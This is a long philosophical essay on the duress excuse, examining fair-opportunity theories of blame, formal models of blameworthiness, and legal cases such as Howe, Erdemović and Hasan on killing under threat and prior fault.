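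To be excused by duress, a person must act because of a threat, or what they reasonably take to be one, and a willing killer does not. Quality of will therefore plays a part in the excuse. It can explain why Erdemović's plea is better than that of a willing soldier beside him, but not why it was too much to ask either of them to die, if it was, when it would not have been too much to ask them to suffer a broken finger.

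## Whether the person had a fair chance to avoid doing wrong, and how far blame is reduced

Another group of theories starts from how much we may ask of people. They hold that blaming someone for a wrong is fair only if they had a fair chance to avoid it. That requires a mind that works well enough and circumstances that leave an acceptable way out. The parent in (b) has such a mind but no acceptable way out.

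### Hart's choosing system

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, asked why the criminal law spares people who act unconsciously, by mistake, under gross coercion or because of certain mental illnesses. He looked for part of the answer in contracts, wills, gifts and marriages, which people use to arrange their own futures with the law's help. If someone signs a contract at gunpoint, the law will not hold them to it, because the gunman has imposed his choice on them.

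Hart suggests that we see the criminal law, too, as a "choosing system". It sets out the penalties for breaking the law and gives people reasons to obey, but leaves the choice to them. People can then predict fairly well whether they will go to prison, because that depends mostly on what they choose to do. Those who do go have at least had whatever satisfaction the crime brought. If the law punished accidents and coerced acts like any others, you could be jailed for stumbling into someone on the pavement, however honest you were.

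The profiteer in (a) could have avoided prison by leaving the car alone, but the parent could resolve never to steal, keep to that for forty years, and still face the gunman's threat. Hart disagrees with Jeremy Bentham because he thinks people should have this protection even if a law without excuses would deter more crime.

The point about satisfaction fits duress less well. Hart himself remarks that people get satisfaction from securing what they judge to be the lesser of two evils, and the parent gets the child back. The better complaint is that the gunman made the parent choose between a living child and a clean record, when an hour earlier the parent could have had both.

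Hart also considers a person whom starvation "forces" to steal. The usual excuses don't help someone so poor, and Hart accepts that the law should perhaps recognize gross economic necessity as an excuse too. Nobody threatens the starving thief, but he may still lack a fair chance to avoid stealing. If excuses depend on whether a person had that chance, there is no obvious reason to require a threat.

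Hart limits his argument to legal systems with organised punishments, and does not think it could defend moral responsibility against a determinist. The argument therefore does not apply to the car's owner, who merely resents the driver and is not imposing published penalties. If the resentment is unfair, it must be for some other reason.

### Capacities and circumstances

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, extend the idea to moral blame. They divide the fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing into "normative competence", which concerns the person's mind, and "situational control", which concerns the circumstances. Normative competence consists of a cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and a volitional capacity to act on that knowledge. A small child who releases a handbrake lacks the cognitive capacity. Someone with a severe phobia of bridges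 may know that they ought to cross one to fetch help but be unable to make themselves do it.

Brink and Nelkin hold that responsibility depends on having these capacities, whether or not the person uses them. The profiteer is to blame because he was able to see that the car was someone else's and walk away, but didn't. If failing to respond to good reasons were itself an excuse, all wrongdoing would be excused, because it always involves that failure.

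The capacity to recognise and follow sufficient reasons comes in degrees. Brink and Nelkin describe two extremes, a person who always does both and a person who would do both in at least one situation. Requiring the first level of capacity for responsibility would excuse everyone who ever did wrong, and requiring only the second would hold almost anybody responsible. In *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, Brink suggests that it is fair to require substantial capacity and to excuse people whose capacity is significantly impaired, even if some remains.

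Duress normally leaves both capacities alone and affects the situation. The table applies the account to some familiar people.

| Person | Can recognise the reasons | Can act on them | Has a fair way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profiteer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The parent facing the gunman | Yes | Yes | No |
| The calm bank teller | Yes | Yes | No |
| The teller whose mind goes blank | Not at that moment | Not at that moment | No |
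| The small child in the car | No | Hardly | Yes |
| The driver paid a million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Strawson classed the small child's plea as an exemption and the parent's as an excuse. Brink and Nelkin think there is no sharp line between the two, and that an exemption is a very broad and lasting excuse. On their view, obstacles to responsibility differ in how many acts they affect, how long they last, and whether they are internal or external to the person. Childhood is internal and affects nearly everything a person does for years, while a gunman's threat is external and affects one act for a few minutes. The panicking teller falls somewhere between, since her panic is brief but internal.

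Agule describes an ordinary excuse as one in which circumstances interfere with a person's opportunity to respond to the reasons for and against an act. The calm teller responded to her reasons rather well, but she had no acceptable way to refuse. Suppose a council lets residents object to a new road for a fee of fifty thousand pounds. All the residents have an opportunity to object, but for almost all of them it isn't a fair one. Similarly, the gunman leaves the parent free to refuse, but only by accepting a harm that nobody should have to accept.

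The soldier at Branjevo who shot prisoners gladly had no better way out than Erdemović did. To avoid excusing him, a fair-chance account must add that the person does wrong because the fair way out is closed. Brink's wording allows for this condition, because he says coercion may "lead" a person into wrongdoing, and the threat did not lead the willing soldier to shoot. The condition brings back some of what matters in quality-of-will accounts.

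### Reasonable firmness

Duress needs a standard for how bad the alternative must be before a person lacks a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. If the threatened person sets that standard, a coward who sends an innocent man to prison to save his own finger is excused. Basing it on what most people would do is no better. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks, and nearly two thirds went on to the highest level. Brink finds nothing like duress here, because the experimenter only made requests and the volunteers had reasonable alternatives to obeying. If he is right, most people may give in to a pressure that does not excuse them.

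Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code offers a defence to people who commit a crime because of unlawful force, or the threat of it, if a "person of reasonable firmness" in their situation would have been unable to resist. This standard depends on neither the individual's own firmness nor the average person's. People who recklessly got themselves into the situation cannot use the defence.

The word "unable" can't quite mean that the threat overbears the person's will, though it sounds like that old theory. Like the calm teller, a person of reasonable firmness might give a robber the code at gunpoint and still refuse to strangle a customer for him. Whether she counts as "unable" to resist depends on what the robber demands, so the standard must include a judgement about how much harm a given threat can excuse.

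The excuse also depends on which traits count as part of being "in their situation". The Code's official commentary counts tangible differences such as size, strength, age and health, but not temperament. English courts draw a similar line. In *R v Bowen* (1996), a man of low intelligence said that he had obtained electrical goods by deception because two men had threatened to petrol-bomb his family. The Court of Appeal accepted that juries could consider characteristics such as age, pregnancy, serious physical disability and recognised mental illness, but not that a defendant was merely timid or easily led. It also did not think that low intelligence, short of mental impairment, made people less able to resist threats.

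It makes some sense to treat age differently from timidity. If a robber threatens to push someone down the stairs, a healthy man of twenty-five risks bruises, but a frail man of eighty risks his life. Age changes how much harm a person faces, whereas timidity changes how much he minds the same harm. Timidity is also easy to fake. Hart notes that it is much harder to prove that someone lost self-control than that they did not know a gun was loaded, and that this is one reason courts ask what a reasonable person would have done.

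People don't choose to be timid any more than they choose to be eighty. If blame is fair only when this particular person had a fair chance to avoid doing wrong, it seems odd to measure that chance by somebody else's courage. Brink could answer that timidity should be treated as a matter of volitional capacity. On that view, a paralysing fear can excuse someone whatever a firmer person would have done, but a fear they could have mastered does not. This doesn't settle the case of people who could have held out, but only with far more effort than most of us would need. Since capacity and the pressure of a situation both come in degrees, it seems fairest to count both together, so that a somewhat timid person facing a fairly serious threat is less to blame than a bold person facing the same threat. A court that must say guilty or not guilty can hardly do this except in sentencing, but the rest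 of us can when we decide how much to blame someone.

### Does the standard restate the verdict?

If we say the parent is not to blame because nobody could fairly have expected them to refuse, we may only be saying that it would be unfair to blame them, which is what we were trying to explain. Morse makes a related complaint in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023), a review of Brink's book *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility*. He credits Hart with introducing the concept of fair opportunity, but says he does not understand what it adds to specific criteria such as competence and situational control.

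The complaint matters little for insanity, since we can find out whether someone could tell right from wrong without first deciding whether to blame them. It is more serious for duress. Whether the parent had enough control over the situation depends on whether refusing was an acceptable option, so applying the criterion already requires a judgement about fairness.

The idea still has some content, because it limits which facts are relevant. These are how bad refusing would be for the person, how serious the wrong is, and whether there was another way out. The strength of the person's desire matters only if it impairs their capacities. The idea also lets us check one verdict against another. We expect jurors to give up several weeks' pay, if they must, to see a trial through. So when a gang threatens to cost a juror the same amount unless he votes to acquit a man he believes guilty, we can't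 easily say that refusing was too much to ask. Brink adds that fair opportunity explains our unease about strict liability, where the law punishes people whether or not they were at fault.

Such comparisons are scarce in the hardest cases, because peaceful societies hardly ever ask ordinary people to give up their lives, as a soldier who must shoot or die would have to. One could ask instead what standard people would agree to in advance, without knowing whether they would be the driver or the owner. Nobody would insist on blaming a parent who gave up a stranger's car to save a child, and few would agree to spend ten years in prison so that a coward could avoid a finger injury. But people choosing in this way might simply agree that the parent may take the car, and the test would then show that taking it is justified rather than excused.

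The charge is partly right, because "could not fairly be expected" does not by itself explain why the parent is excused. The phrase does indicate what kind of argument we need, and in many cases that argument is easy to supply.

Fair opportunity may also fail to cover everything that bears on blame. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's theory does not explain why it matters morally that a person didn't know they were doing wrong. A person may have had every chance to work out that an act was wrong and still never have realised it. Even if Husak is right, his objection does not undermine the account of duress, because the parent knows whose car it is and so is not ignorant of the wrong.

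### A bribe that is just as hard to refuse

The sleepless, indebted driver in (c) may find it as hard to refuse as the parent does. On a fair-chance account, this difficulty is not enough to excuse him, because he can walk away from the car and would be left with nothing worse than his old debts.

The driver cannot complain that turning down a million is too much to expect of him. An economist would count the lost million as a cost, and in one sense it is, but everyone else who leaves the car alone goes without the million too. The parent can make that complaint, because refusing would mean losing a child, and people do not ordinarily lose their children by being honest. This difference is a reason to measure losses from a baseline.

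The baseline may not settle whether someone has an excuse, though. The mother who steals a car so that a millionaire will pay for her dying child's treatment seems to have one, although refusing would only leave things as they were. We can't fairly ask anyone to let a child die to spare a stranger's car. The indebted driver's situation is unpleasant, but we ask people to put up with worse. If he owed the money to someone who was about to break his legs, he would have a better excuse, but because of the lender's threat, not the size of the bribe.

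The struggle may still reduce blame a little, because a week without sleep weakens a person's self-control and Brink's account allows a partial excuse for that. But the account would allow the same partial excuse for a man who had lain awake all week planning to steal the car for himself.

### How much less to blame

Brink treats what a wrongdoer deserves as wrongdoing multiplied by responsibility. If stealing a car counts for 10 and killing a stranger for 200, a fully responsible thief deserves 10, while a killer whose responsibility a threat has cut to a tenth still deserves 20. A killer with no responsibility deserves nothing, however terrible the killing. This explains why a threat can excuse someone almost entirely and still leave a good deal of blame.

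Brink calls the seriousness of a wrong and the person's responsibility for it independent variables, but in cases of duress they do not seem to be independent. The same threat at gunpoint may remove all responsibility when the gunman demands a car, but reduce it much less when he demands a killing. We therefore have to know how bad the wrong is before we can say how responsible the person was for it.

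Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a formula for degrees of blame that counts the cost of doing otherwise. They start from Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Bob's choice made all the difference to whether Tom lived, yet we do not usually blame him. In their formula, the blame for an act, compared with some alternative, is

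*δ* × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

where, in the case of the car:

- *a* is what the driver did, taking the car, and *a*′ is the alternative, refusing.
- *δ* is how much likelier *a* made the bad outcome than *a*′ would have, and is zero if *a* made it no likelier. The bad outcome here is that the owner loses the car.
- *c*(*a*) and *c*(*a*′) are the expected costs of the two acts to the driver, which can include effort, distress, danger and death. If refusing costs no more than taking the car, the "max" makes the extra cost zero, and there is no reduction.
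- *N* is a number greater than the cost of any available act. The larger it is, the less the costs reduce blame.

If there are several alternatives, we work out the figure for each and use the highest.

Suppose the owner has a one in ten chance of losing the car even if the driver refuses, so *δ* is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Suppose also that the driver loses nothing by taking the car, and that the person making the threat always keeps his word. Let a scratch on the driver's own car count as a loss of 1, a broken arm as 100 and the death of the driver's child as 1,000. When *N* is 1,100, the blame for taking the car under threat of the child's death is 0.9 × (1,100 − 1,000) / 1,100, or about 0.08. The table gives the blame for other threats and other values of *N*.

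| Threat | Extra cost of refusing | Blame if *N* = 1,100 | Blame if *N* = 2,000 | Blame if *N* = 10,000 | Blame if *N* is 10% above the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scratched car | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| A broken arm | 100 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| The child's death | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

How much the parent is to blame depends almost entirely on *N*. When *N* is 1,100, they are hardly to blame. When it is 10,000, they are almost as much to blame as someone who stole a car to save their paintwork. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective and expect *N* to vary with the situation. But to compare drivers, we have to hold *N* fixed for all of them. In the last column, *N* is always ten per cent above the cost of refusing, so the scratch excuses as much as the gun does.

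No permitted value of *N* fully excuses the parent. *N* must be larger than any cost, so a little blame always remains if the act made the outcome likelier. Blame disappears only when *δ* is zero, which can happen for reasons that should not excuse the person. If a second thief was waiting to take the same car, the profiteer's theft made its loss no likelier, so under the formula he bears no blame for that loss.

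The formula also leaves out how bad the outcome is, because *δ* measures only probability. With the same *N*, a driver who kills a stranger to save the child is no more to blame for the death than the parent is for the car. One could set *N* at 1,100 when the gunman demands a car and 10,000 when he demands a killing. But *N* would then be a numerical version of reasonable firmness, based on how much sacrifice we think people should make rather than do a particular wrong, which the formula does not determine.

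The rule of taking the highest figure works better. Suppose the parent could press a silent alarm, at no risk, that would cut the chance of losing the car to 30 per cent. The formula then compares taking the car with pressing the alarm, and the parent's blame rises from 0.08 to 0.70. Courts similarly deny the defence to people who had a safe way out.

But suppose pressing the alarm carries a 10 per cent risk that the gunman will kill the child. The expected cost is a tenth of 1,000, or 100, and with *N* at 1,100 the parent's blame comes to 0.64. This is much too high, since hardly anyone would blame a parent for refusing to take that risk to save a stranger's car. Because the formula reduces blame in strict proportion to the expected cost, a moderate risk of something terrible reduces blame far less than the certainty of it would.

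Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct for unreasonable beliefs. If a driver who has had several beers sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely, they would use the probability he should have assigned to it. They don't correct for unreasonable preferences, since they take the costs from the person's own values. A driver who would rather lose a limb than have his car's paint scratched therefore gets a large reduction in blame for stealing a car to protect that paint. We could fix this by using the costs that a person of reasonable firmness would feel.

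How much we blame the bribed driver depends on how we set up the model. If losing the chance of a million counts as a cost of refusing, and we value it at 200, his blame falls from 0.90 to 0.74. If it doesn't count, his blame stays at 0.90. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that which costs to include is partly up to the modeller. Their definition also makes whether someone with a gun to their head acts intentionally depend on the model. The person does if the model lists refusing as an available act, but not if yielding is the only one.

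### The price of prevention

Logicians have tried to do without a constant like *N*. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) first define a group of people as blameable for an outcome if it happened and they had a strategy that would have prevented it, however great a sacrifice that strategy required. Their example is a man in California whose four-year-old grandson found his gun and accidentally shot a two-year-old cousin. The grandfather never meant anyone to die, but he could have locked the gun away. By this definition the parent in (b) is as blameable as the profiteer, because each could have left the car alone. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that such principles have limits, and mention coercion as one.

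Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, take into account the cost of preventing the outcome. They call a group blameable at a cost *s* if the outcome happened and the group could have prevented it at a cost of no more than *s*. The higher the minimum cost of prevention, the less the group is to blame. Their example is the death of Little Yueyue, a two-year-old girl who was run over by a van in the Chinese city of Foshan in 2011. Eighteen people passed her before somebody helped. In a simplified version there are three passers-by, and helping costs 1,000 yuan in medical bills. Either of the first two could have saved her, so each is blameable at 1,000 but not at 999. The third came too late to save her and is not blameable at any cost.

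In the car case, the driver who feared a scratch is blameable at a price of 1, and the parent only at 1,000, so the logic ranks the two correctly. By one of its axioms, someone blameable at one price is also blameable at any higher price, as "no more than" implies. But no axiom sets the price at which blame should stop, so we cannot tell from the ranking whether the parent is a little to blame or not at all.

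Cao and Naumov also distinguish two ways of measuring a sacrifice. Suppose one passer-by was on his way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child. Paying the girl's medical bill would have cost him no more than he was about to spend anyway, so his "relative" sacrifice would have been zero. His "absolute" sacrifice would have been the full 1,000 yuan. The absolute measure seems better here, because his child would have gone without the wheelchair. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the relative measure, which seems better for threats. If the driver knows that the gunman will shoot the child whatever the driver does, refusing causes no additional loss. Under the absolute measure, the child's death would still count as part of the driver's sacrifice in refusing.

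None of these models includes who made the threat. If the car belongs to the gunman, he can hardly complain when the parent drives it away and later sells it to pay for the child's treatment, but what the parent would lose by refusing is the same as if the car were a stranger's. The models also leave out whether the threat was wrongful. A convicted robber might steal a car to escape the police and avoid serving ten years, while a kidnapped woman might steal one because her kidnappers will otherwise hold her for ten years. If the two would suffer equally, the models reduce their blame equally. Yet the robber has no excuse at all, because he can fairly be asked to bear those ten years. By the same test, the driver escaping the flood has an excuse, although nobody has threatened him.

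## Killing under threat, prior fault and long-term abuse

English courts allow duress as a defence to almost every crime, but not to murder or attempted murder, however serious the threat.

### An innocent life for one's own

The modern authority is *R v Howe & Bannister* (1987). Howe, 19, and Bannister, 20, took orders from Murray, who was 35. One night they kicked and punched a 17-year-old boy, having heard that they would get similar treatment if they disobeyed. Another member of the group then strangled him. The next night Murray ordered Howe and Bannister to strangle a 19-year-old man, and they did. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled that duress could not be a defence to murder. It also overruled its own decision in *Lynch* (1975), which had let an accomplice to murder plead duress.

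The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, quotes Lord Hailsham's main argument in its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025). Hailsham argued that a reasonable man might reflect that an innocent person's life is worth at least as much as his own, so the man cannot claim that killing is the lesser evil. Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law should ever give anyone the right to choose which innocent person dies.

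Both arguments are good objections to treating duress as a justification. Taking one life to save one does not reduce the number of deaths, and the victim has done nothing to forfeit the protection of the law. But an excuse does not give anyone a right to choose. A court that acquits an insane killer does not give insane people permission to kill, and it could similarly excuse Bannister without saying that he acted acceptably.

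The rule also has odd results. In English law a killing is murder even if the killer intended only serious injury. Suppose a gunman orders a passer-by to stab a stranger in the leg. The passer-by can plead duress and go free if the stranger recovers, but is guilty of murder and must receive a life sentence if the stranger dies of the wound a week later. The threat, the choice and the passer-by's concern for the stranger are the same either way. Duress is also available to someone who conspires to murder, but not to someone who attempts it. Lord Brandon, one of the judges in *Howe*, thought it neither logical nor just that duress should be a complete defence to every lesser crime but not even a partial defence to murder.

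### Whether the law may demand heroism

The best-known argument for extending the defence to killing is Justice Rumpff's in the South African case *State v Goliath*. He reasoned that the criminal law should never demand more than we can expect of an ordinary person. Ordinary people value their own lives above other people's, and only heroes give up their lives for others. So a law that refuses the defence to every killer holds threatened people to a standard most of us would fail. The Model Penal Code's drafters also called such a law hypocritical, because it holds the defendant to "a standard that his judges are not prepared to affirm" they could meet themselves.

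Rumpff's heroes sound like rescuers, such as a swimmer who drowns while saving a stranger. Someone who refuses to kill may also die, but he has a duty not to kill strangers, and that duty is stronger than any the swimmer has to risk his life for them. It therefore seems fair to ask for a greater sacrifice from a hostage ordered to kill than from the swimmer. Matthew Hale, whose treatise shaped the English rule, wrote without qualification that a threatened man "ought rather to die himself, than kill an innocent".

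Even if Hale was right about what the man ought to do, we should not necessarily blame the man for failing to do it. The stranger's claim not to be killed makes the killing wrong, but it doesn't make it easier for the man to accept his own death. Excuses are useful when very few people could do what morality requires. The hypocrisy charge is weaker, since a judge may convict people of taking bribes even if he suspects that he would have taken them had he been poor. But it does give judges a reason to be modest about condemning people who fail under pressure that the judges have never faced.

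Defenders of the rule also appeal to public safety. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, warned that criminals could protect their agents from punishment by threatening to kill them. In *Lynch*, Lord Simon feared "a charter for terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers". This danger might justify convicting the person threatened, but it cannot show that he is to blame. Stephen accepted that compulsion reduces moral guilt, and wanted courts to reduce the sentence accordingly.

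### The Erdemović appeal

In the appeal of Dražen Erdemović, the soldier who joined in the shootings at Branjevo farm after being threatened with death, the majority also treated duress as a reason for a lighter sentence. A trial chamber had sentenced him to ten years in 1996. In October 1997 the appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier charged with war crimes or crimes against humanity that involve killing innocent people.

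Judges McDonald and Vohrah of the ICTY explained the majority's reasons in a joint opinion. They found that civil-law countries generally allow the defence in principle for all crimes, while nearly all common-law countries refuse it for murder. They found no common rule, so they considered which rule would best serve the laws of war. Those laws exist to protect people at the mercy of armed men, and officers in wartime often threaten soldiers who hesitate. The judges also thought a soldier should resist threats to his own life better than a civilian, because he has accepted the risk of violent death.

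They denied that this demands heroism, because a court can recognise human weakness by reducing the sentence or, in some cases, imposing no punishment. They could give this answer because the tribunal had no mandatory sentences. An English judge cannot give it in a murder case, where a life sentence is mandatory and only the minimum term can vary.

Judge Cassese of the ICTY dissented, and thought that a lighter sentence misses the point. A court that convicts someone, however leniently, declares that he should have behaved differently. If it goes so far as not to record a conviction, it has in effect acquitted him. Cassese wanted the tribunal to apply the ordinary conditions of duress to killing as well:

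- The person faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
- There was no adequate way to avert it.
- The crime was not out of proportion to the harm threatened.
- The person had not brought the situation about voluntarily.

Cassese accepted that a killer will rarely meet the proportionality condition, and perhaps never when he saves his own life by taking the victim's. But perhaps the prisoners at Branjevo would have died whatever Erdemović did. Cassese imagined a van driver who discovers that he has brought prisoners to their execution. To make sure he cannot safely report what he has seen, the executioners order him to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed himself. If he refuses, the prisoners will still die, and so will he.

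Judge Stephen of the ICTY, the other dissenter, argued that the English rule grew out of a different kind of case. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), starving sailors adrift in a boat killed and ate the ship's boy. They chose between his life and theirs, which was also the kind of choice Hale had in mind. The writers who followed Hale did not consider a choice between one death and two. Yet one of Stephen's examples goes beyond this distinction. He thought it would be "strange justice" to deny the defence to a civilian whom an armed man suddenly orders to kill a stranger, although the stranger might well have lived if the civilian had refused.

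The majority refused to make an exception for victims who would have died anyway. They pointed out that such an exception would acquit a member of a firing squad but convict a parent who shot someone to save a child, if the parent's refusal would have saved the victim. Few people could have resisted either threat. This is a good objection to treating the futility of refusing as the only thing that matters, but it does not settle whether to convict both killers or excuse both. The majority's reason for convicting both was what they called "an absolute moral postulate".

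In *Duress, Demanding Heroism and Proportionality*, Chiesa (2008) argues that the majority and Cassese were both wrong to treat duress as a justification. In Chiesa's view, the prisoners' certain death does not make it right to shoot them, but it should excuse a soldier whose resistance would have been useless. Chiesa also argues that the case for an excuse weakens as the crime becomes more serious, so the number of victims weakens Erdemović's claim to an excuse even though the futility of refusing supports it.

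Separating the two pleas this way seems right. Each prisoner still had a complaint against the man who shot him, even if another soldier was ready to do it. But it is much harder to justify asking somebody to die when his death would save no one. If Erdemović could have saved seventy people by refusing, it would be far easier to argue that he should have accepted death.

The argument from futility has an awkward consequence for groups. Suppose a commander threatens ten soldiers separately, and each knows that the other nine will shoot. No soldier could save anyone by refusing alone, yet the prisoners die because the soldiers comply. The argument may excuse all ten and leave only the commander to blame. This may be correct if none of them could organise a joint refusal. If they could have refused together and survived, the plea should fail because they had another way out.

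A majority of the judges agreed that Erdemović had not understood the charges when he pleaded guilty, so they sent the case back. In January 1998 he pleaded guilty to a war crime, and the prosecutor withdrew the charge of a crime against humanity. The tribunal then reduced his sentence from ten years to five.

Erdemović still had the power to choose. Brooks (2003), in *Law in the Heart of Darkness*, reports that Erdemović asked his commander to spare an elderly prisoner who had once helped some Serbs, and that he later said he had tried not to shoot the youngest. This counts against explaining his excuse by an overborne will, and suggests he still had some regard for the victims. But if refusing could have saved them, his excuse would have been weaker even though his regard for them would have been the same. An account based on a fair chance to avoid wrongdoing can explain this difference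 more easily, provided it considers what refusing would achieve as well as what the person would lose by it.

### Laws that do not exclude killing

Section 35 of the German criminal code excuses people who break the law to avert a grave danger to themselves or someone close to them, and it has no exception for killing. The Model Penal Code has no exception either, so a jury may ask whether a person of reasonable firmness would have given in. The Code can even justify a killing that saves more lives than it takes, as Lyons notes. But few American states have adopted its rule on duress in full, and most still refuse the defence for murder.

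| Law | Duress as a defence to killing an innocent person |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | None for murder or attempted murder |
| Most American states | None for murder |
| Model Penal Code | Available if a person of reasonable firmness would have given in |
| German code | Available unless the person could be expected to accept the danger |
| ICTY | None for soldiers, but a lighter sentence |
| International Criminal Court | Possible, if the person did not intend a greater harm than the one threatened |

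Other codes make no exception for murder but reach much the same result by requiring the harm done to be proportionate to the harm threatened. In the last months of the Second World War, three Norwegian policemen took part in executing a fellow Norwegian whom a Nazi court had condemned. After the war, a Norwegian court accepted that they had acted under a grave threat, but it refused to call the killing lawful or to exempt them from punishment.

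German cases show why some people distrust a wider defence. In 1954 a court in Dortmund tried 19 members of a police company that had taken 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto to a forest and shot them. It acquitted all but one on the ground of duress. Cassese relied on such cases as precedents, but had serious doubts that the facts in most of them were true. In a British trial of men who had murdered recaptured airmen, the prosecutor asked the defence for one example of someone killed for refusing such an order, and the defence produced none.

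Bad acquittals of this kind show that courts need good evidence of the threat, not that a real threat of death could never excuse a killing. In 2006 the Law Commission tried to meet this difficulty by recommending that duress become a full defence to murder, but only for a threat of death or life-threatening harm, and only if the defendant proved it on the balance of probabilities. In other English cases the prosecution has to disprove duress. The Commission thought it fair to shift the burden because duress is easy to invent and hard to disprove. Andrew Ashworth, a criminal lawyer, replied that defendants have the same trouble with proof when it is one person's word against another's, and that nobody should face conviction for failing to prove their innocence.

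The Commission also compared duress with provocation, which already reduced murder to manslaughter. Someone who kills under provocation is not trying to save an innocent life, so it seemed odd to treat the threatened killer less leniently. Critics preferred a middle course. Rogers argued that anyone who kills intentionally decides that one innocent life is worth more than another, which is not their decision to make. Rogers would have convicted the coerced killer of second-degree murder, without necessarily sending them to prison. William Wilson wanted a separate offence that avoided both the mandatory sentence and the word "murder".

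The government did not adopt the recommendation, and *Howe* remains the law. But the Law Commission has reopened the subject. According to its *Law of homicide* (2026), a consultation paper published in June 2026 proposed keeping the mandatory life sentence only for people who intended to kill. A passer-by who stabbed a stranger in the leg under threat would then escape the mandatory sentence, even without a defence. The Commission also proposed a verdict of "murder with a partial defence". It plans to consult on duress and the other defences in summer 2027 and to publish its final report in 2028.

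A partial defence would suit anyone who thinks blame comes in degrees. It would fit Sarch's view that a threat can lower the regard we may fairly demand without removing the demand. It would not satisfy Rosen, who thinks that a decent person can kill under threat of death without being to blame at all. A partial defence is hardest to explain on the lesser-evil account, which gives no reason to reduce the blame for a killing that was not the lesser evil. Yet even the judges who refuse the defence usually want to reduce the punishment.

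### Walking into the threat

A person who faces a severe enough threat can still lose the defence of duress because of how they came to face it. In *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), a House of Lords case, the defendant had worked as a driver for people who organised prostitution and had links to violent drug dealers. He said he committed a burglary because of threats to himself and his family, and that an armed man went with him to the scene.

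*R v Hasan (2005)* held that people lose the defence of duress if they voluntarily associated with criminals and foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, the risk of being threatened with violence. They need not have foreseen what crime the criminals would demand. Lord Bingham reasoned that such a person has "voluntarily surrendered his will to the domination of another". He also thought the law should discourage people from associating with known criminals.

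Someone who joins a gang of armed robbers should not have the same plea of duress as a parent whom a stranger threatens at gunpoint in the street. An account based only on the moment of the crime cannot explain this difference, because the gang member may be just as afraid as the parent and, once the gun is at his head, has no better way out.

In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander argues that the difficulty disappears if we judge each act separately. Frank wants to kill Frida but fears a murder conviction. He knows that the Mob also wants her dead but cannot get into her house, and that she would let him in. So he goes to the Mob's headquarters, hoping they will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. They do, and he kills her.

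Alexander would grant Frank the excuse for the killing considered on its own. But Frank was not under threat when he set out for the headquarters, and by going there he launched a plan to have Frida killed. That earlier act makes him guilty of purposeful homicide. Alexander compares him to Molly, who stands in a ship's cabin pointing a knife at her enemy and waits for a large wave to throw her across the room. Molly is plainly a murderer, even though she does nothing voluntary as she flies through the air.

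Frank may not deserve even the first half of this verdict. If he still wants Frida dead when he reaches her door, he resembles the willing soldier at Branjevo, who would have fired without the threat. The two halves are easier to separate if Frank changes his mind on the way, so that he wants to spare her and kills her only because the Mob will otherwise kill him. His claim to be excused for the killing is then as good as any other hostage's, but he is still to blame for going to the Mob.

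This method treats the driver in *Hasan* differently from how English law does. Suppose a hundred people take jobs as drivers for criminals, each knowing there is a one in twenty chance of being forced to commit a burglary, and five of them are forced to. English law convicts those five of burglary but does not convict the other 95 of anything for taking the job. On Alexander's view, all hundred are equally culpable for taking the same risk, if their reasons were equally bad, and none is as culpable as a burglar who chose the crime freely.

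Alexander also measures culpability by the risks that people believe they are creating. On this view, a naive driver who never realised that his employers were violent would not be culpable for taking the job, although *Hasan* denies him the defence if he ought to have realised it. Alexander's view may be too generous, since we sometimes blame people for failing to think. But carelessness about whom one works for is a different and usually smaller fault than burglary. The Model Penal Code partly recognises this, since negligence in getting into the situation removes the defence only for crimes that a person can commit negligently, whereas recklessness removes it for every crime.

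Erdemović might have lost his defence on this ground too. Cassese wanted a trial court to find out whether Erdemović's unit was intent on breaking the laws of war, and whether he knew or should have known this when he joined, or failed to leave once he found out. Brooks gives some evidence in Erdemović's favour. He was short of money with a pregnant wife, and he asked for that unit because it included Croats like him and was not a combat unit. Rumours of atrocities had spread by then, but most concerned paramilitaries and police. If he had little reason to expect an order to shoot prisoners, it seems wrong to treat the massacre as something he accepted when he enlisted.

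An account based on fair opportunity explains the relevance of prior fault reasonably well, because the gang member had a safe way to avoid the crime when he decided whether to join. Whether an earlier opportunity counts against someone depends on whether they had good reason to avoid the risk at the time. The parent could have avoided the gunman by staying at home that day, but nobody would hold that against them. Theories that excuse people because their will was overborne cannot explain why prior fault matters, since terror can overcome the will just as completely in someone who was foolish a year earlier.

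### Living under someone's control

In *Hasan*, Baroness Hale thought it dangerous to deny the defence to anyone who should have expected threats of any kind. A battered wife may know that her husband will use threats to make her cook and clean. Hale thought she should still have the defence if he uses the same threats to make her shoplift. On a strict reading of the majority's rule, her defence would depend on whether continuing to live with him counted as voluntarily associating with a criminal.

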